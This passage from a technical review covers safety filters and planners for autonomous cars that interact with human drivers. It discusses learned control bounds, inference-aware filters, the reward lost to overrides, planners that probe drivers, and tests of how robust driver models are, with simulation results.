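A filter can also learn bounds on the driver's acceleration from what the driver has done so far, without a model of rationality. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with deliberately narrow bounds of ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. Whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside the bounds, the system widens them just enough to include it.

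The system builds this into the planner instead of adding a separate filter. The planner computes two trajectories that are identical for the first 0.4 s. It optimizes one for efficiency, using an ordinary prediction of the human's path. The other must avoid everywhere the human could go within the learned bounds, so the car always has a fallback when the two trajectories diverge.

The researchers tested this on a recorded motorway scene in which a car moves partway across the lanes, pauses and then abruptly cuts in. They varied the distance at which the autonomous car approached and ran each of 11 settings three times.

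| What the planner assumes about the human | Collisions | Average speed | Closest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a single predicted path | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Stays within the learned bounds | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |
| May accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |

With the learned bounds, the car drove almost as fast as the riskiest version and avoided the collisions that version had. But all 33 runs are variations on one cut-in, and the car kept much less distance than it did with the worst-case bounds.

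Yang and colleagues' bounds can only grow, so a driver who brakes hard once has wide bounds for the rest of the encounter. In Tian and colleagues' system, renewed evidence of cooperation can narrow them again. Tian and colleagues' system also starts with several possible explanations of a new driver's behavior, including that the driver is nearly random, while Yang and colleagues' bounds initially allow for barely any change in speed. With these bounds, the car can't detect that a driver is willing to swerve until the driver has begun to swerve, and the safety proof covers only actions within the bounds learned so far.

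### Allowing for what the car will learn

When a filter widens its bounds, a car that was safe can end up in the unsafe set. In the braking example, a car following at 12 m has 2 m to spare if the human can brake at up to 6 m/s². If the human then does something unexpected and the filter widens the bound to 8 m/s², the margin drops to −6.3 m, although neither car has moved. This happens because the filter calculated the first margin as though the bound would never change, so it left no room for a wider one.

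*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes future changes of this kind in the safety calculation. Its main example is a car approaching a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can walk in either direction at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can travel in only one direction at up to 8 m/s. Each type has its own control bounds, and the car keeps a probability for each type. The filter guards against the combined bounds of all types whose current probability is at least a threshold, such as 0.2. It drops the other types but restores them if their probability recovers.

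The state now consists of the positions and speeds, x, together with the car's probabilities, b. Calling this combined state z, the backward calculation in its simplest form is

V(z) = min { ℓ(x), max over u in U, min over d in D(z), of V(z′) }

ℓ(x) and U have the same meanings as before. The new symbols mean the following:

- D(z) is the set of actions the filter guards against, which depends on the car's current probabilities.
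- z′ is the state one step later, including the probabilities after the car has observed the action d.

In the worst case, the other person may now deceive the car by first behaving ambiguously, so that it cannot tell which type of person it is facing, and later exploiting that confusion to cause a collision. The car can also act to find out which type it is facing. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car steered left, the person moved to block it in a way that revealed they were a pedestrian, and the car then passed safely on the other side.

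The guarantee depends on the *inference hypothesis*, which assumes that the person's next action always belongs to at least one type to which the car assigns a high enough probability. The car must therefore identify the person's type before they do something only that type would do.

Hu and colleagues first tested the idea in a version simple enough for them to calculate V accurately, running each method 1,000 times. A run failed if the car hit the person or left the road. In a second set of runs, the simulated person broke the inference hypothesis by taking actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05.

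| What the car guards against | Failures when the hypothesis holds | Average time when it holds | Failures when it does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Types above the threshold, without allowing for future learning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| All types, always | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Types above the threshold, allowing for future learning | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

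The car that allowed for future learning had no failures when the hypothesis held, and it was almost as fast as one that assumed the most likely type. When the hypothesis failed, it lost most of its safety advantage over the method in the second row. Only the car that always guarded against both types remained safe.

The full version of the example adds nine possible destinations for the person. Its state has 18 numbers, too many for an exact calculation, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the solution. The new method failed in 5.7% of runs against an opponent trained to cause collisions within the inferred bounds, and in 36.4% when the opponent could exceed them. A car that guarded against all types failed in 22.3% and 8.1% of runs, respectively, but in most of its other runs it did not reach its goal within ten seconds.

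Few pedestrians try to deceive a car into hitting them. With a noisily rational person who was just walking to a destination, the new method failed in 0.5% of runs, compared with 5.2% for the car that guarded against all types. That car should have been the safest in theory, but its neural network had learned a poor approximation of a very demanding problem. Wide bounds therefore do not automatically make a filter safer when engineers have to approximate the unsafe set.

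Hu and colleagues also tested the method on a car turning across the autonomous car's path at one junction from the Waymo dataset. Instead of named types, they used up to 64 paths from a neural predictor. The simulated driver learned to intercept the autonomous car by making small changes in its driving that greatly shifted the predictions. A planner that treated the latest prediction as correct and replanned at every step collided, while the new method slowed early enough that it could still avoid a collision.

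### Measuring how often the car's beliefs are wrong

Because neural networks only approximate the solution, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies directly. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) replaces it with a statistical guarantee, using the same pedestrian example. In 20,000 simulated runs against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the filter failed 438 times. From this, Hu calculates that the filter is safe in at least 97.34% of runs, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that this figure is too high.

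The person acted outside the car's inferred bounds in 475 of the runs, and 338 of those (about 71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 runs, where the bounds were right, 100 (about 0.5%) ended in failure.

Most situations don't need a more cautious filter, so Hu trained a program to recognize starting situations in which the car's beliefs are likely to go wrong. The program rejected just under 5% of all starting situations. In a rejected situation, the car would have to use a more conservative filter or hand control to a human driver. In 20,000 runs from the remaining situations, the filter failed 107 times, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The car's beliefs had been wrong in 101 of those failures.

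The percentages apply only to the simulated opponent in the test. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent did. That is reasonable, but the proof does not cover it. The calculation also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the overall pattern of encounters. This assumption may fail at a merge, where the other driver reacts to every override.

### Confidence in the filter and in the planner

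A filter's safety value V may be wrong, as well as its driver model. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses errors in V when a neural network has learned it. The method compares V at one moment with V after the next observation, and uses the difference to adjust the point at which the filter takes over. This limits the average rate of actions that the learned V classifies as unsafe, but it may not limit collisions if V is badly wrong.

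Borquez and Fisac (October 2026) adjust the filter according to confidence in the planner. The planner in their simulated racing car is a program trained on tracks with gentle left-hand bends. A second program, trained on the same sensor readings as the planner, tries to reconstruct the current readings. It reconstructs them poorly when the surroundings are unfamiliar, so a large error means low confidence.

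The filter is a control barrier function with a variable setting γ:

h(next step) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

Here h is the clearance the car would keep from the edge of the track if it made its best emergency stop. At full confidence γ is 0.55, so the car may use at most 55% of its remaining clearance in one step. At zero confidence γ is 0.08, and the limit is 8%. As long as the filter's assumptions about the car hold, every setting is safe, so a mistake about confidence can slow the car but not make it unsafe.

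The earlier comparison of the cautious and permissive settings used these two values without adjustment. With normal grip, the adjusting filter completed all 60 laps, averaging 30.2 s per lap, about the same as the permissive setting. With reduced grip, where the permissive setting had led to crashes, it again completed all 60 laps, averaging 30.8 s, half a second faster than the cautious setting.

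The confidence measure could not detect the loss of grip. Confidence fell at sharp corners because the planner had never trained on them, and these happen to be where low grip is most dangerous. On a slippery but familiar bend, confidence would have stayed high and the filter would have stayed permissive. Borquez and Fisac state that the method adds safety only if confidence is low where the filter's own assumptions fail.

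These tests included no other drivers. A planner merging at a roundabout could be highly confident because it has handled that roundabout thousands of times, even though the driver in front is looking at a phone. A filter that relied only on the planner's confidence would then be at its most permissive.

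## How much reward overrides cost, and planners that anticipate them

Filters that adjust to the other driver reduce overrides by shrinking the unsafe set. A planner can also reduce overrides by predicting when the filter would act and choosing a different manoeuvre. How much reward this recovers depends on why the car was losing reward.

### Three sources of lost reward

Suppose an autonomous car attempts the same merge many times, and its reward counts only progress and comfort. The following rewards are invented.

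| How the car drives | Average reward | Loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has no filter | 100 | – |
| The car drives as well as it can while staying safe against anything these drivers would really do | 95 | 5 |
| The car drives as well as it can within the limits of a worst-case filter | 80 | 15 |
| The planner does not account for the worst-case filter | 70 | 10 |

The *safety loss* of 5 is unavoidable. Some drivers do keep going, so a car that must never hit them has to give up some merges that would probably have worked.

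The *conservatism loss* of 15 comes from control bounds that are wider than these drivers require. For example, the filter guards against a driver who accelerates hard at the merging car, which none of them would do. Adjusting filters are meant to reduce this loss.

The *planning loss* of 10 arises because the planner optimizes a drive that the filter will not allow. In the earlier merging example, the car earns 1 if it merges and the driver yields, −2 if it merges and the driver keeps going, and 0 if it waits. When the driver yields with probability 0.73, the planner calculates an expected reward of 0.19 from merging, so the car starts to pull in. If a worst-case filter always stops the car at the edge of the lane, and braking there earns −0.5, the car does worse than the 0 it would have earned by waiting.

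The car may try again a moment later because the planner still predicts that merging is worthwhile. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "chattering". The planner repeatedly proposes unsafe actions, the filter overrides them, and the car's movements oscillate.

Now suppose the filter stops the car with probability *q*, and the merge succeeds whenever the filter does not act. The expected value of attempting the merge is (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* = 1 − 1.5*q*, so the car should attempt it only if *q* is below two thirds. The planner therefore has to predict the filter's behaviour as well as the driver's.

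The three losses are linked. Narrower control bounds also reduce the planning loss, because the car can carry out more of what the planner proposes. Some of the extra reward with Tian and colleagues' adjusting filter may therefore have come from a smaller planning loss.

The safety loss can be negative if the reward penalizes collisions or near misses. This may be why Tian and colleagues' car earned more reward with more overrides when the simulated driver ignored the car.

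### Training with the filter in place

Oh and colleagues prove that a planner can, in principle, eliminate the planning loss. Their planner uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The filter is part of its training environment, so every action the planner proposes passes through the filter, and the planner is rewarded for what the car actually does.

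The proof assumes a *perfect filter*, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the car in the largest set of states from which the car can avoid failure indefinitely.

According to the theorem, a planner that is optimal in this filtered environment and then drives with the same filter earns as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails. (A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.) If training stops slightly short of the optimum, the car's long-run reward falls short of the best safe policy's by at most the same amount.

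The main step in the proof is the equation

max over u in U of Q(x, φ(x, u)) = max over u in U_safe(x) of Q(x, u)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the current state, and u is an action the planner could propose.
- U is the set of all such actions, and U_safe(x) contains the ones that are safe in state x.
- φ(x, u) is the action the car carries out after the filter has checked u.
- Q(x, u) is the total reward the car can expect after action u, with later rewards counting for less.

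The filter lets through only safe actions, and the planner can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both sides of the equation therefore maximize over the same set of actions and have the same maximum. Since this is true in every state, the best total reward is also the same.

An optimal planner may have a high override rate, because it loses no reward by proposing an unsafe action if the filter replaces that action with the best safe one available.

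Besides a perfect filter, the theorem has several conditions:

- Every training run starts in a state from which the car can stay safe.
- The reward for each action is bounded.
- The filter, the reward and the way the world responds to each action do not change over time.
- The learning method would also converge on problems of this kind without a filter, and it still explores enough when the filter is in place.

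In traffic, the results of the car's actions change if other drivers begin to treat it differently as they get used to it. A filter that resizes its unsafe set during the drive also makes planning harder, because it may allow an action at one moment and block the same action in the same position at the next. The planner would need to include the filter's current estimates in its state.

The theorem also doesn't reduce the conservatism loss, because "the best safe policy" depends on what the filter treats as possible. If the filter guards against a driver who accelerates into the merging car, it will block the merge however long the planner trains. Training finds the best driving this filter allows. In the invented example, this raises the reward from 70 to 80, but the engineers would have to change the control bounds to reach 95.

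Oh and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a small two-wheel-drive robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In another, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing the wall. The researchers used one filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre ending in a stop, as in model predictive shielding, and another that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety.

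The robot never broke a safety rule in five training runs of each task with the simulating filter. With the neural network filter it sometimes did, but less often than either of two planners trained without a filter. Both filtered planners eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the planner with the simulating filter earned clearly more and learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

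These results support the theorem, but the pillars and walls did not move, so the filter needed no assumptions about other drivers. Oh and colleagues also did not add a filter to a planner trained without one, a comparison that would have measured the planning loss directly.

### A limit on the total loss

A planner that already exists may be too expensive to retrain. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, published in November, give a limit on how much reward such a planner can lose when engineers add a filter:

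loss ≤ √2 γε√δ / (1 − γ)²

The symbols mean the following:

- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- ε is the most that one action can raise or lower the expected total reward, compared with the planner's usual behaviour.
- δ is an upper limit, over all states, on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the filtered and unfiltered behaviour. The divergence is zero if the filter changes nothing, and it is large if the car often does things the planner would rarely choose.

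The loss here is the full difference between driving without the filter and with it, which is 30 in the invented example. The formula does not divide the loss into parts.

The limit is very loose for long drives. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can never exceed 100. With ε = 1 and a small divergence δ of 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 1,400, which is too high to be useful. The theorem also requires δ to be finite. If the filter brakes fully where the planner never would, δ is infinite and the theorem does not apply. This may well happen with hard overrides at a merge.

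The theorem is more useful as a design principle, which is to replace the planner's action with one the planner might have chosen anyway. Jun and Joa's filter takes several weighted candidate manoeuvres from the planner and searches for the most probable safe path under the whole mixture.

They tested it in a simulated car park with four spaces. In 50 runs, a wall blocked the planner's preferred spaces. A filter that tracked only the preferred manoeuvre stopped the car every time, while the new filter led the car to another space in all 50 runs. Without the wall, the simpler filter succeeded in all 50 runs and earned slightly more reward than the new one, which succeeded in 49. Both filters used a two-second lookahead in these runs, and neither caused a collision.

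The planner's average reward was 528 in an empty car park and 366 with the new filter and the wall present. There was no other traffic. Part of the difference comes from having to drive around obstacles, so it overstates how much the filter reduces reward.

### Planning around future overrides

SHARP, the planner by Hu and colleagues mentioned earlier, predicts overrides during the drive instead of learning about them in training. It minimizes the expected total cost

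E[ Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k) ], where u_k = φ(x_k, π_k)

The symbols mean the following:

- k numbers the steps of the plan.
- ℓ is the cost of one step, for example for leaving the intended lane or accelerating hard.
- π_k is the action planned for step k, which can depend on what the car will have observed by then.
- φ is the filter, as before, so u_k is the action the car will actually carry out.

An ordinary planner treats u_k and π_k as the same. SHARP includes the cost of predicted overrides, so it can choose a slightly slower manoeuvre that is less likely to end in hard braking.

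An exact solution is out of reach except in very simple cases. Even with only five possible human actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences to consider. SHARP therefore builds a *scenario tree*, a small set of possible futures that share a beginning and then branch:

1. The planner starts from the current positions and speeds, and from probabilities for the human's rationality parameter β and intention, such as which lane they prefer.
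2. It simulates one future in which the human always takes the most likely action. At each step, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and checks whether the filter would override the car. If so, it marks the step and uses the filter's action.
3. It returns to an early step, tries several other human actions there, and keeps the one whose future differs most from those already in the tree. It repeats this until the tree has 70 steps in total.
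4. It optimizes the car's actions across the whole tree, weighting each branch by its probability. At the marked steps, it adds a simplified version of the filter as a constraint.
5. The car carries out only the first action, after the real filter has checked it, and the planner starts again.

Many planners of this type add the most probable branches first. SHARP instead adds branches that cover different futures, because overrides are often triggered by unlikely human actions. Errors in the tree can make the car less efficient but not less safe, since the real filter can still override the plan. Solving for a plan took 60 ms on average, well within the 200 ms between steps.

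Hu and colleagues compared SHARP with two planners that did not predict overrides, one with no safety term and one with a penalty for getting too close to the human's car. All three planners used the same Hamilton-Jacobi filter and the same method of estimating the human's intentions. The autonomous car either overtook a human driver on a motorway or met one at a junction. For each scenario, the researchers replayed 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

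SHARP performed at least 16% better on average than a planner that did not account for its filter. On the motorway, it also had lower costs and fewer overrides than the planner with the proximity penalty. Such a penalty discourages the car from being close to the human even when the filter would not intervene, and may be too weak when it would.

In one run, the human driver was about to move to the right-hand lane. SHARP predicted this, kept the autonomous car behind the human in the left-hand lane without any overrides, and overtook when there was room. The planner with the proximity penalty triggered more overrides and took a less efficient path.

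All the planners had the same filter, so these results are good evidence of a real planning loss. But SHARP's model assumes that the human does not react to the autonomous car, and the drivers in replayed recordings could not react. The assumption keeps the calculation fast because the planner's choices then do not affect the probabilities of the human's actions.

The researchers therefore repeated the motorway test with a simulated driver who used a standard car-following model, had a reaction time of one second, and changed lanes at random. SHARP again outperformed the planner with the proximity penalty over 50 runs. When the driver reacted in unpredicted ways, the estimate of β fell and the predictions became less certain.

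In a car-following model, a driver slows for a vehicle ahead but does not negotiate. At a merge, a planner with SHARP's model would not predict that pulling in could get the driver to make room. It might wait unnecessarily because it predicts an override that would never happen.

### Acting to learn about the driver

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) extends SHARP with a model of how the other driver responds. The car can then plan its movements partly to learn what the driver is like (*probing*). For example, it might edge towards the lane marking to see whether the driver slows down. *Dual control* is the general name for methods whose actions both pursue a goal and reduce uncertainty.

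Engineers can make a planner probe by adding a bonus for information to its reward, but they then have to decide how large the bonus should be. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022), an earlier version of the work without the filter, shows how to avoid this choice. Its planner simulates what the car would learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge later. A planner that solved this problem exactly would probe only as far as doing so improved the expected result.

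Suppose that in the merging example, an attentive driver yields with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. The car can probe first, which lowers its reward by 0.1. An attentive driver eases off in response with probability 0.9, and a distracted one does so by chance with probability 0.1.

| Probability that the driver is attentive | Merge now | Wait | Probe, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
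| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.49 |

In the first case, a planner that cannot predict what it will learn chooses to wait. If the car probes, the driver eases off half the time. A driver who eases off is attentive with probability 0.9 and yields with probability 0.82, which makes merging worth 0.46. If the driver does not ease off, the car waits and has lost only the 0.1 from probing. In the second case, the car already has enough information, so probing wastes time.

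An exact calculation over many steps is again too slow, so Hu and colleagues' scenario tree includes learning in the first few steps and none after that. The resulting plan approximates the best balance between learning and progress but may not achieve it.

Probing also makes the planning loss more likely, because a car learns most about another driver by getting close to them, and the filter tends to act when the cars are close. The extended planner therefore predicts overrides as SHARP does, but it bases its predictions on how the driver is expected to respond to the car's own movements.

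The researchers first compared this planner with an unfiltered probing planner tuned for safety. The new planner's cost was about 19% lower in 50 motorway simulations and 25% lower in 50 simulations with a pedestrian at a junction. The new planner had no collisions in either test, and the unfiltered one had none on the motorway. The new planner adds both the filter and the prediction of overrides, so this comparison does not isolate the planning loss. It does suggest that a planner can be more cautious when it has to be safe without a filter.

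A second experiment used the same filter for every planner and replayed 50 recorded drivers from the Waymo data.

| Planner | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Probes and predicts overrides | 1.09 |
| Probes without predicting overrides | 1.35 |
| Probes because of a bonus for information | 1.57 |
| Three planners that do not probe | 1.81 to 1.89 |

Predicting overrides lowered the cost by another 19%, from 1.35 to 1.09. Hu and colleagues describe this difference as not statistically significant (*p* = 0.024), although the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They expected a weak result because recorded drivers cannot respond to probing. The reduction is still similar to SHARP's improvement of at least 16%.

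The planner was also tested with two one-tenth-scale cars. It drove one, and the other, also autonomous, made room with a probability and delay that varied between runs. In one set of matched runs, a planner that probed without predicting overrides wobbled when the filter made an emergency correction. A planner that predicted overrides without probing never overtook, because it never tested whether the other car would move aside. The planner that did both overtook smoothly, almost as well as one that received the other car's plans by radio.

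Each planner had only five runs, but the failures show why a planner needs both to predict overrides and to learn about the driver. A car that only predicts overrides can be too cautious to complete its task.

### When to stop probing

Probing takes time and may annoy the other driver, and it becomes less useful as the car learns more. In the second row of the merging example, probing improves the decision by only 0.01, less than its cost of 0.1. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, November 2026) builds this decline in usefulness into the planner.

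They describe the driver with one number, such as how aggressive they are, and keep an estimate of it with a variance *s*. They then define *clarity* as

c = 1 / (1 + s)

Clarity approaches 1 as the uncertainty disappears. The planner's cost includes a penalty proportional to 1 − c, which encourages the car to probe while clarity is low. An observation that halves a variance of 1 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67. An equally informative observation at a variance of 0.1 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.92. The incentive to probe therefore fades without a separate stopping rule.

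Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the optimization, probing can raise the rest of the planned cost by at most λ(1 − c), where λ is the weight of the penalty and c is clarity. This limit is 0.5λ when clarity is 0.5 and 0.09λ when it is 0.91.

Clarity also sets the safety margin. The planner requires the average margin across the worst 5% of predicted outcomes to exceed a minimum proportional to *s*. As the car learns about the driver, it probes less and accepts a smaller margin, so the method also addresses some of the conservatism loss.

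The researchers tested versions of the planner with different parts removed, in 2,880 simulated merges and junction crossings.

| Planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty about the driver | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Has a fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without an adjusting margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probes, with an adjusting margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

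The complete planner was more than two seconds faster than the fixed-margin planner but had almost twice the collision rate. That trade-off may be acceptable in a simulation, though perhaps not on a road.

In separate tests with 500 runs per scenario, the complete planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of junction crossings. Wang and colleagues' own implementation of dual control with override prediction succeeded in 91.4% and 90.4%. At the merge, the two planners had 6 and 8 collisions (1.2% and 1.6%), so they were about equally safe. Another dual-control method completed both tasks fastest and succeeded almost as often as the complete planner.

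None of these planners matches the collision-free simulation record of Hu and colleagues' filtered car, although the tests were different. Wang and colleagues' system heavily penalizes violations of its safety requirement but does not rule them out, and it has no separate filter to prevent them.

The method also assumes that the driver's character does not change during the encounter. If an attentive driver looks down at a phone after the car has stopped probing, clarity stays high and the margin stays small when it should be larger.

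### Using the safety value to guide the planner

SHARP predicts overrides one at a time, which requires a model of the driver and a tree of possible futures. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) uses a simpler method. It calculates the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value V in advance and uses it in both the planner and the filter, which is a control barrier function. The planner penalizes a proposed path wherever V is negative, which steers it away from states where the filter would have to act.

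The planner is a *diffusion* method, which starts with random sequences of controls and refines them in rounds. In each round, it simulates 2,000 variations and moves towards their average, weighted in favor of those with lower costs. The random start helps it find very different solutions, such as turning ahead of another car or waiting for it to pass. It predicts that human drivers will keep the same speed and direction, so it relies on V to allow for anything else they might do.

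The researchers simulated a U-turn into a lane with two human-driven cars, on a model road at one-quarter scale. Each driver was randomly cooperative (gave way), oblivious (ignored the autonomous car) or adversarial (accelerated as hard as possible to get through first). Each planner had 100 trials, with ten seconds for each turn.

| Planner | Completed turns | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
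| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |
| DualGuard-MPPI | 80% | 0% | 7.39 s |
| Diffusion planner with a distance penalty and no filter | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
| Conventional optimizer with collision constraints | 0% | 0% | – |

DualShield was 0.4 s slower than the unfiltered diffusion planner, which crashed in one trial out of ten. The combined loss from all three sources was therefore small on this task, at least in time. The conventional optimizer avoided collisions by never completing the turn.

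DualGuard-MPPI, an earlier method that also combines a planner with a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, was slower than DualShield and failed in a fifth of the trials. This comparison does not show how much DualShield gained from anticipating overrides, because DualGuard-MPPI also uses V to reject unsafe paths while planning. DualGuard-MPPI also searches by making small changes to its current plan, which makes it harder to switch to a completely different manoeuvre. To isolate the effect of the planner's penalty, Yang and colleagues would have had to run DualShield with its filter but without that penalty.

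DualShield is also currently too slow for a real car. Each plan took 0.78 s to compute, but the simulation required a new one every 0.1 s. The researchers expect faster hardware and code to shorten the computation time.

There were no collisions in 100 trials, but even if the trials were independent, the collision rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because the trials used only ten randomly generated starting situations.

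The adversarial drivers were also less dangerous than they sound. The filter was designed for human drivers who accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 10 degrees per second, and the adversarial drivers stayed within these limits.

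## When a driver behaves outside the model

Real drivers are not bound by a simulation's limits. They can depart from a car's model in four main ways, which affect the planner and the filter differently.

### Four kinds of departure

A driver may have different preferences from those in the model, such as caring more about arriving on time and less about passing close to another car. The planner then overestimates the chance that the driver will yield. A worst-case filter still protects the car because it does not use preferences, but a filter that derives its control bounds from the modelled reward may exclude the action the driver is about to take. Impatient and patient drivers act alike much of the time, so evidence of the difference builds up slowly. The car may detect the difference in time if it starts with plenty of space.

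A driver may also have a goal that is missing from the model, such as a driveway just past the roundabout. Until the two routes separate, the driver's actions fit the expected goal, so the car can't detect the different one. After that, the planner's predicted path is wrong, and so is any unsafe set that depends on it. A worst-case filter again handles this case because it doesn't rely on the predicted path. A drop in model confidence can also give the car time to stop, as in Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene.

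A planner that relies on the other driver to make room will fail if that driver does not react to the car at all. So will a filter that relies on some response, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes that a driver behind will brake. Tian and colleagues' filter also failed to prevent some collisions with an unresponsive driver when it did not check its model. Attentive and distracted drivers look the same until the car starts to pull in, because an attentive driver has no reason to slow down before then.

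Finally, the driver may accelerate, brake or steer beyond the assumed bounds. The planner and the filter can then both fail, because the filter has let the planner enter states that have no guaranteed escape. Detecting the unexpected behavior may not prevent a crash. In the earlier braking example, the autonomous car responds half a second after the human brakes harder than assumed, but still hits the human's car. A worst-case filter fails in this way only if its engineers underestimated what the human's car can physically do.

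A driver who keeps going at a merge may have different preferences from those the model assumes, have an unknown goal, or not be reacting. These cases can look the same, so the car can detect that its model is wrong without learning what to replace it with.

### How small an error can cause a collision

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, developed a way to search for collisions caused by drivers who deviate slightly from a learned reward. They measure the deviation with a number δ:

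|R(x, u, d) − R†(x, u, d)| < δ for all x, u and d

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the starting state, and u and d are the sequences of actions that the car and the driver take over the planning horizon.
- R is the driver's total reward according to the learned model.
- R† is the driver's true total reward, which may include things the model leaves out.

The search holds the car's plan u\* fixed and looks for the driver's actions that give the car the lowest reward. These actions must be the best ones for the driver under some true reward within δ of the learned one. Nobody could check every such reward, but the researchers prove that the requirement is equivalent to a much simpler one:

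R(x, u\*, d) > R\* − 2δ

Here R\* is the highest learned reward the driver could get in response to the car's plan. The factor of two arises because the true reward can be up to δ higher for the dangerous actions and up to δ lower for the expected ones. In the merging example, yielding is worth one unit more than continuing, so an error of just over half a unit in each value can make a perfectly rational driver continue.

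An optimization program can search under this condition in about a quarter of a second. The researchers applied it to two simulated scenarios in which the car is safe if the learned reward is exactly right. When the car changed lanes in front of a human driver, a deviation of 0.025 produced a riskier manoeuvre, and collisions became possible at 0.11. When the car crossed an intersection, collisions became possible at 0.025.

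These deviations are small under the Boltzmann model, with β = 1, that the researchers used to learn the reward. At the two thresholds, the driver who collides gives up less than 0.22 and 0.05 units of learned reward, respectively. If the tests used the same reward scale, the colliding trajectories are at least 80% and 95% as probable as the best one. The planner leaves them out because it models the driver as always choosing the best trajectory.

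To estimate a realistic δ, the researchers asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times and compared the choices with the learned reward. They settled on 0.1, which is far above the threshold for the intersection and just below the one for the lane change. They give the confidence level as 0.74, but they define that symbol as the tolerated error, which would make the confidence only 0.26, though the lane change passes on either reading.

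The search does not allow for replanning, and the car had no separate safety filter, so a real system might avoid some of these collisions. But the search can also get stuck on a local worst case, so it may have missed collisions at smaller deviations.

### How long detection takes

A car that updates its model during the drive still needs time to correct a wrong model. Suppose the car starts with 9 to 1 odds favoring β = 1 over β = 0.1, and the driver repeatedly fails to yield. If yielding is worth one unit more than not yielding, a driver fails to yield with probability 0.269 at β = 1 and 0.475 at β = 0.1. Each failure therefore divides the odds by 0.475/0.269, or about 1.77.

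To reverse the 9-to-1 odds, the car has to divide them by 81. Seven failures divide them by 54 and eight divide them by 95, so the car needs eight independent observations. At 0.2 s each, these take 1.6 s, during which a car moving at 20 m/s covers 32 m.

| Failures to yield | Time | Distance covered | Odds of β = 1 over β = 0.1 | Predicted chance of yielding | Expected reward for merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
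| 0 | 0 s | 0 m | 9 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 12 m | 1.6 to 1 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 s | 16 m | 0.9 to 1 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 1.6 s | 32 m | 0.1 to 1 | 0.54 | −0.37 |

The planner stops trying to merge after three failures, well before the odds reverse, because merging was only slightly better than waiting initially. A filter may take longer. In the earlier example with 500 trajectories, the filter includes hard acceleration in its bounds again after four failures, when the probability of β = 0.1 exceeds 0.5.

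A driver who was looking at a phone 0.2 s ago is probably still looking at it, so eight readings in a row contain less information than eight independent readings would. Attentive drivers also take time to react, and a car that doesn't allow for this may abandon a merge just before a cooperative driver starts to brake. If the car instead ignores the first second, the odds reverse after 2.6 s and 52 m.

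If the car had given the same 9 to 1 odds to β = 20 instead of β = 1, a single failure to yield would be enough to reverse them. The odds would become about 26 million to 1 against β = 20 when the car had travelled only 4 m.

A sharper model can be refuted sooner because it makes stronger predictions, but those predictions also lead the planner to take more risk. Before the first observation, the car with the sharper model predicts a 0.95 chance that the other driver will yield, while the car with the less sharp model predicts 0.71. Suppose a successful merge still has a reward of 1, but the penalty for a failed one can vary. At 0.71, the planner attempts the merge only if the penalty is below about 2.5. At 0.95, it accepts a penalty of up to 20, so it will try to merge into much tighter gaps. In such a gap, the car may have no safe action left after as little as 0.2 s. A filter that takes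 its control bounds from the same model will also have a smaller unsafe set, so it may not stop the attempt.

### Testing driver models against real traffic

The detection problem would matter less if learned models were nearly always right. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, found that researchers rarely check a model's accuracy before building it into a planner. They propose checking first whether the model produces the same manoeuvre as real drivers, and then whether its timing and safety margins are similar to theirs.

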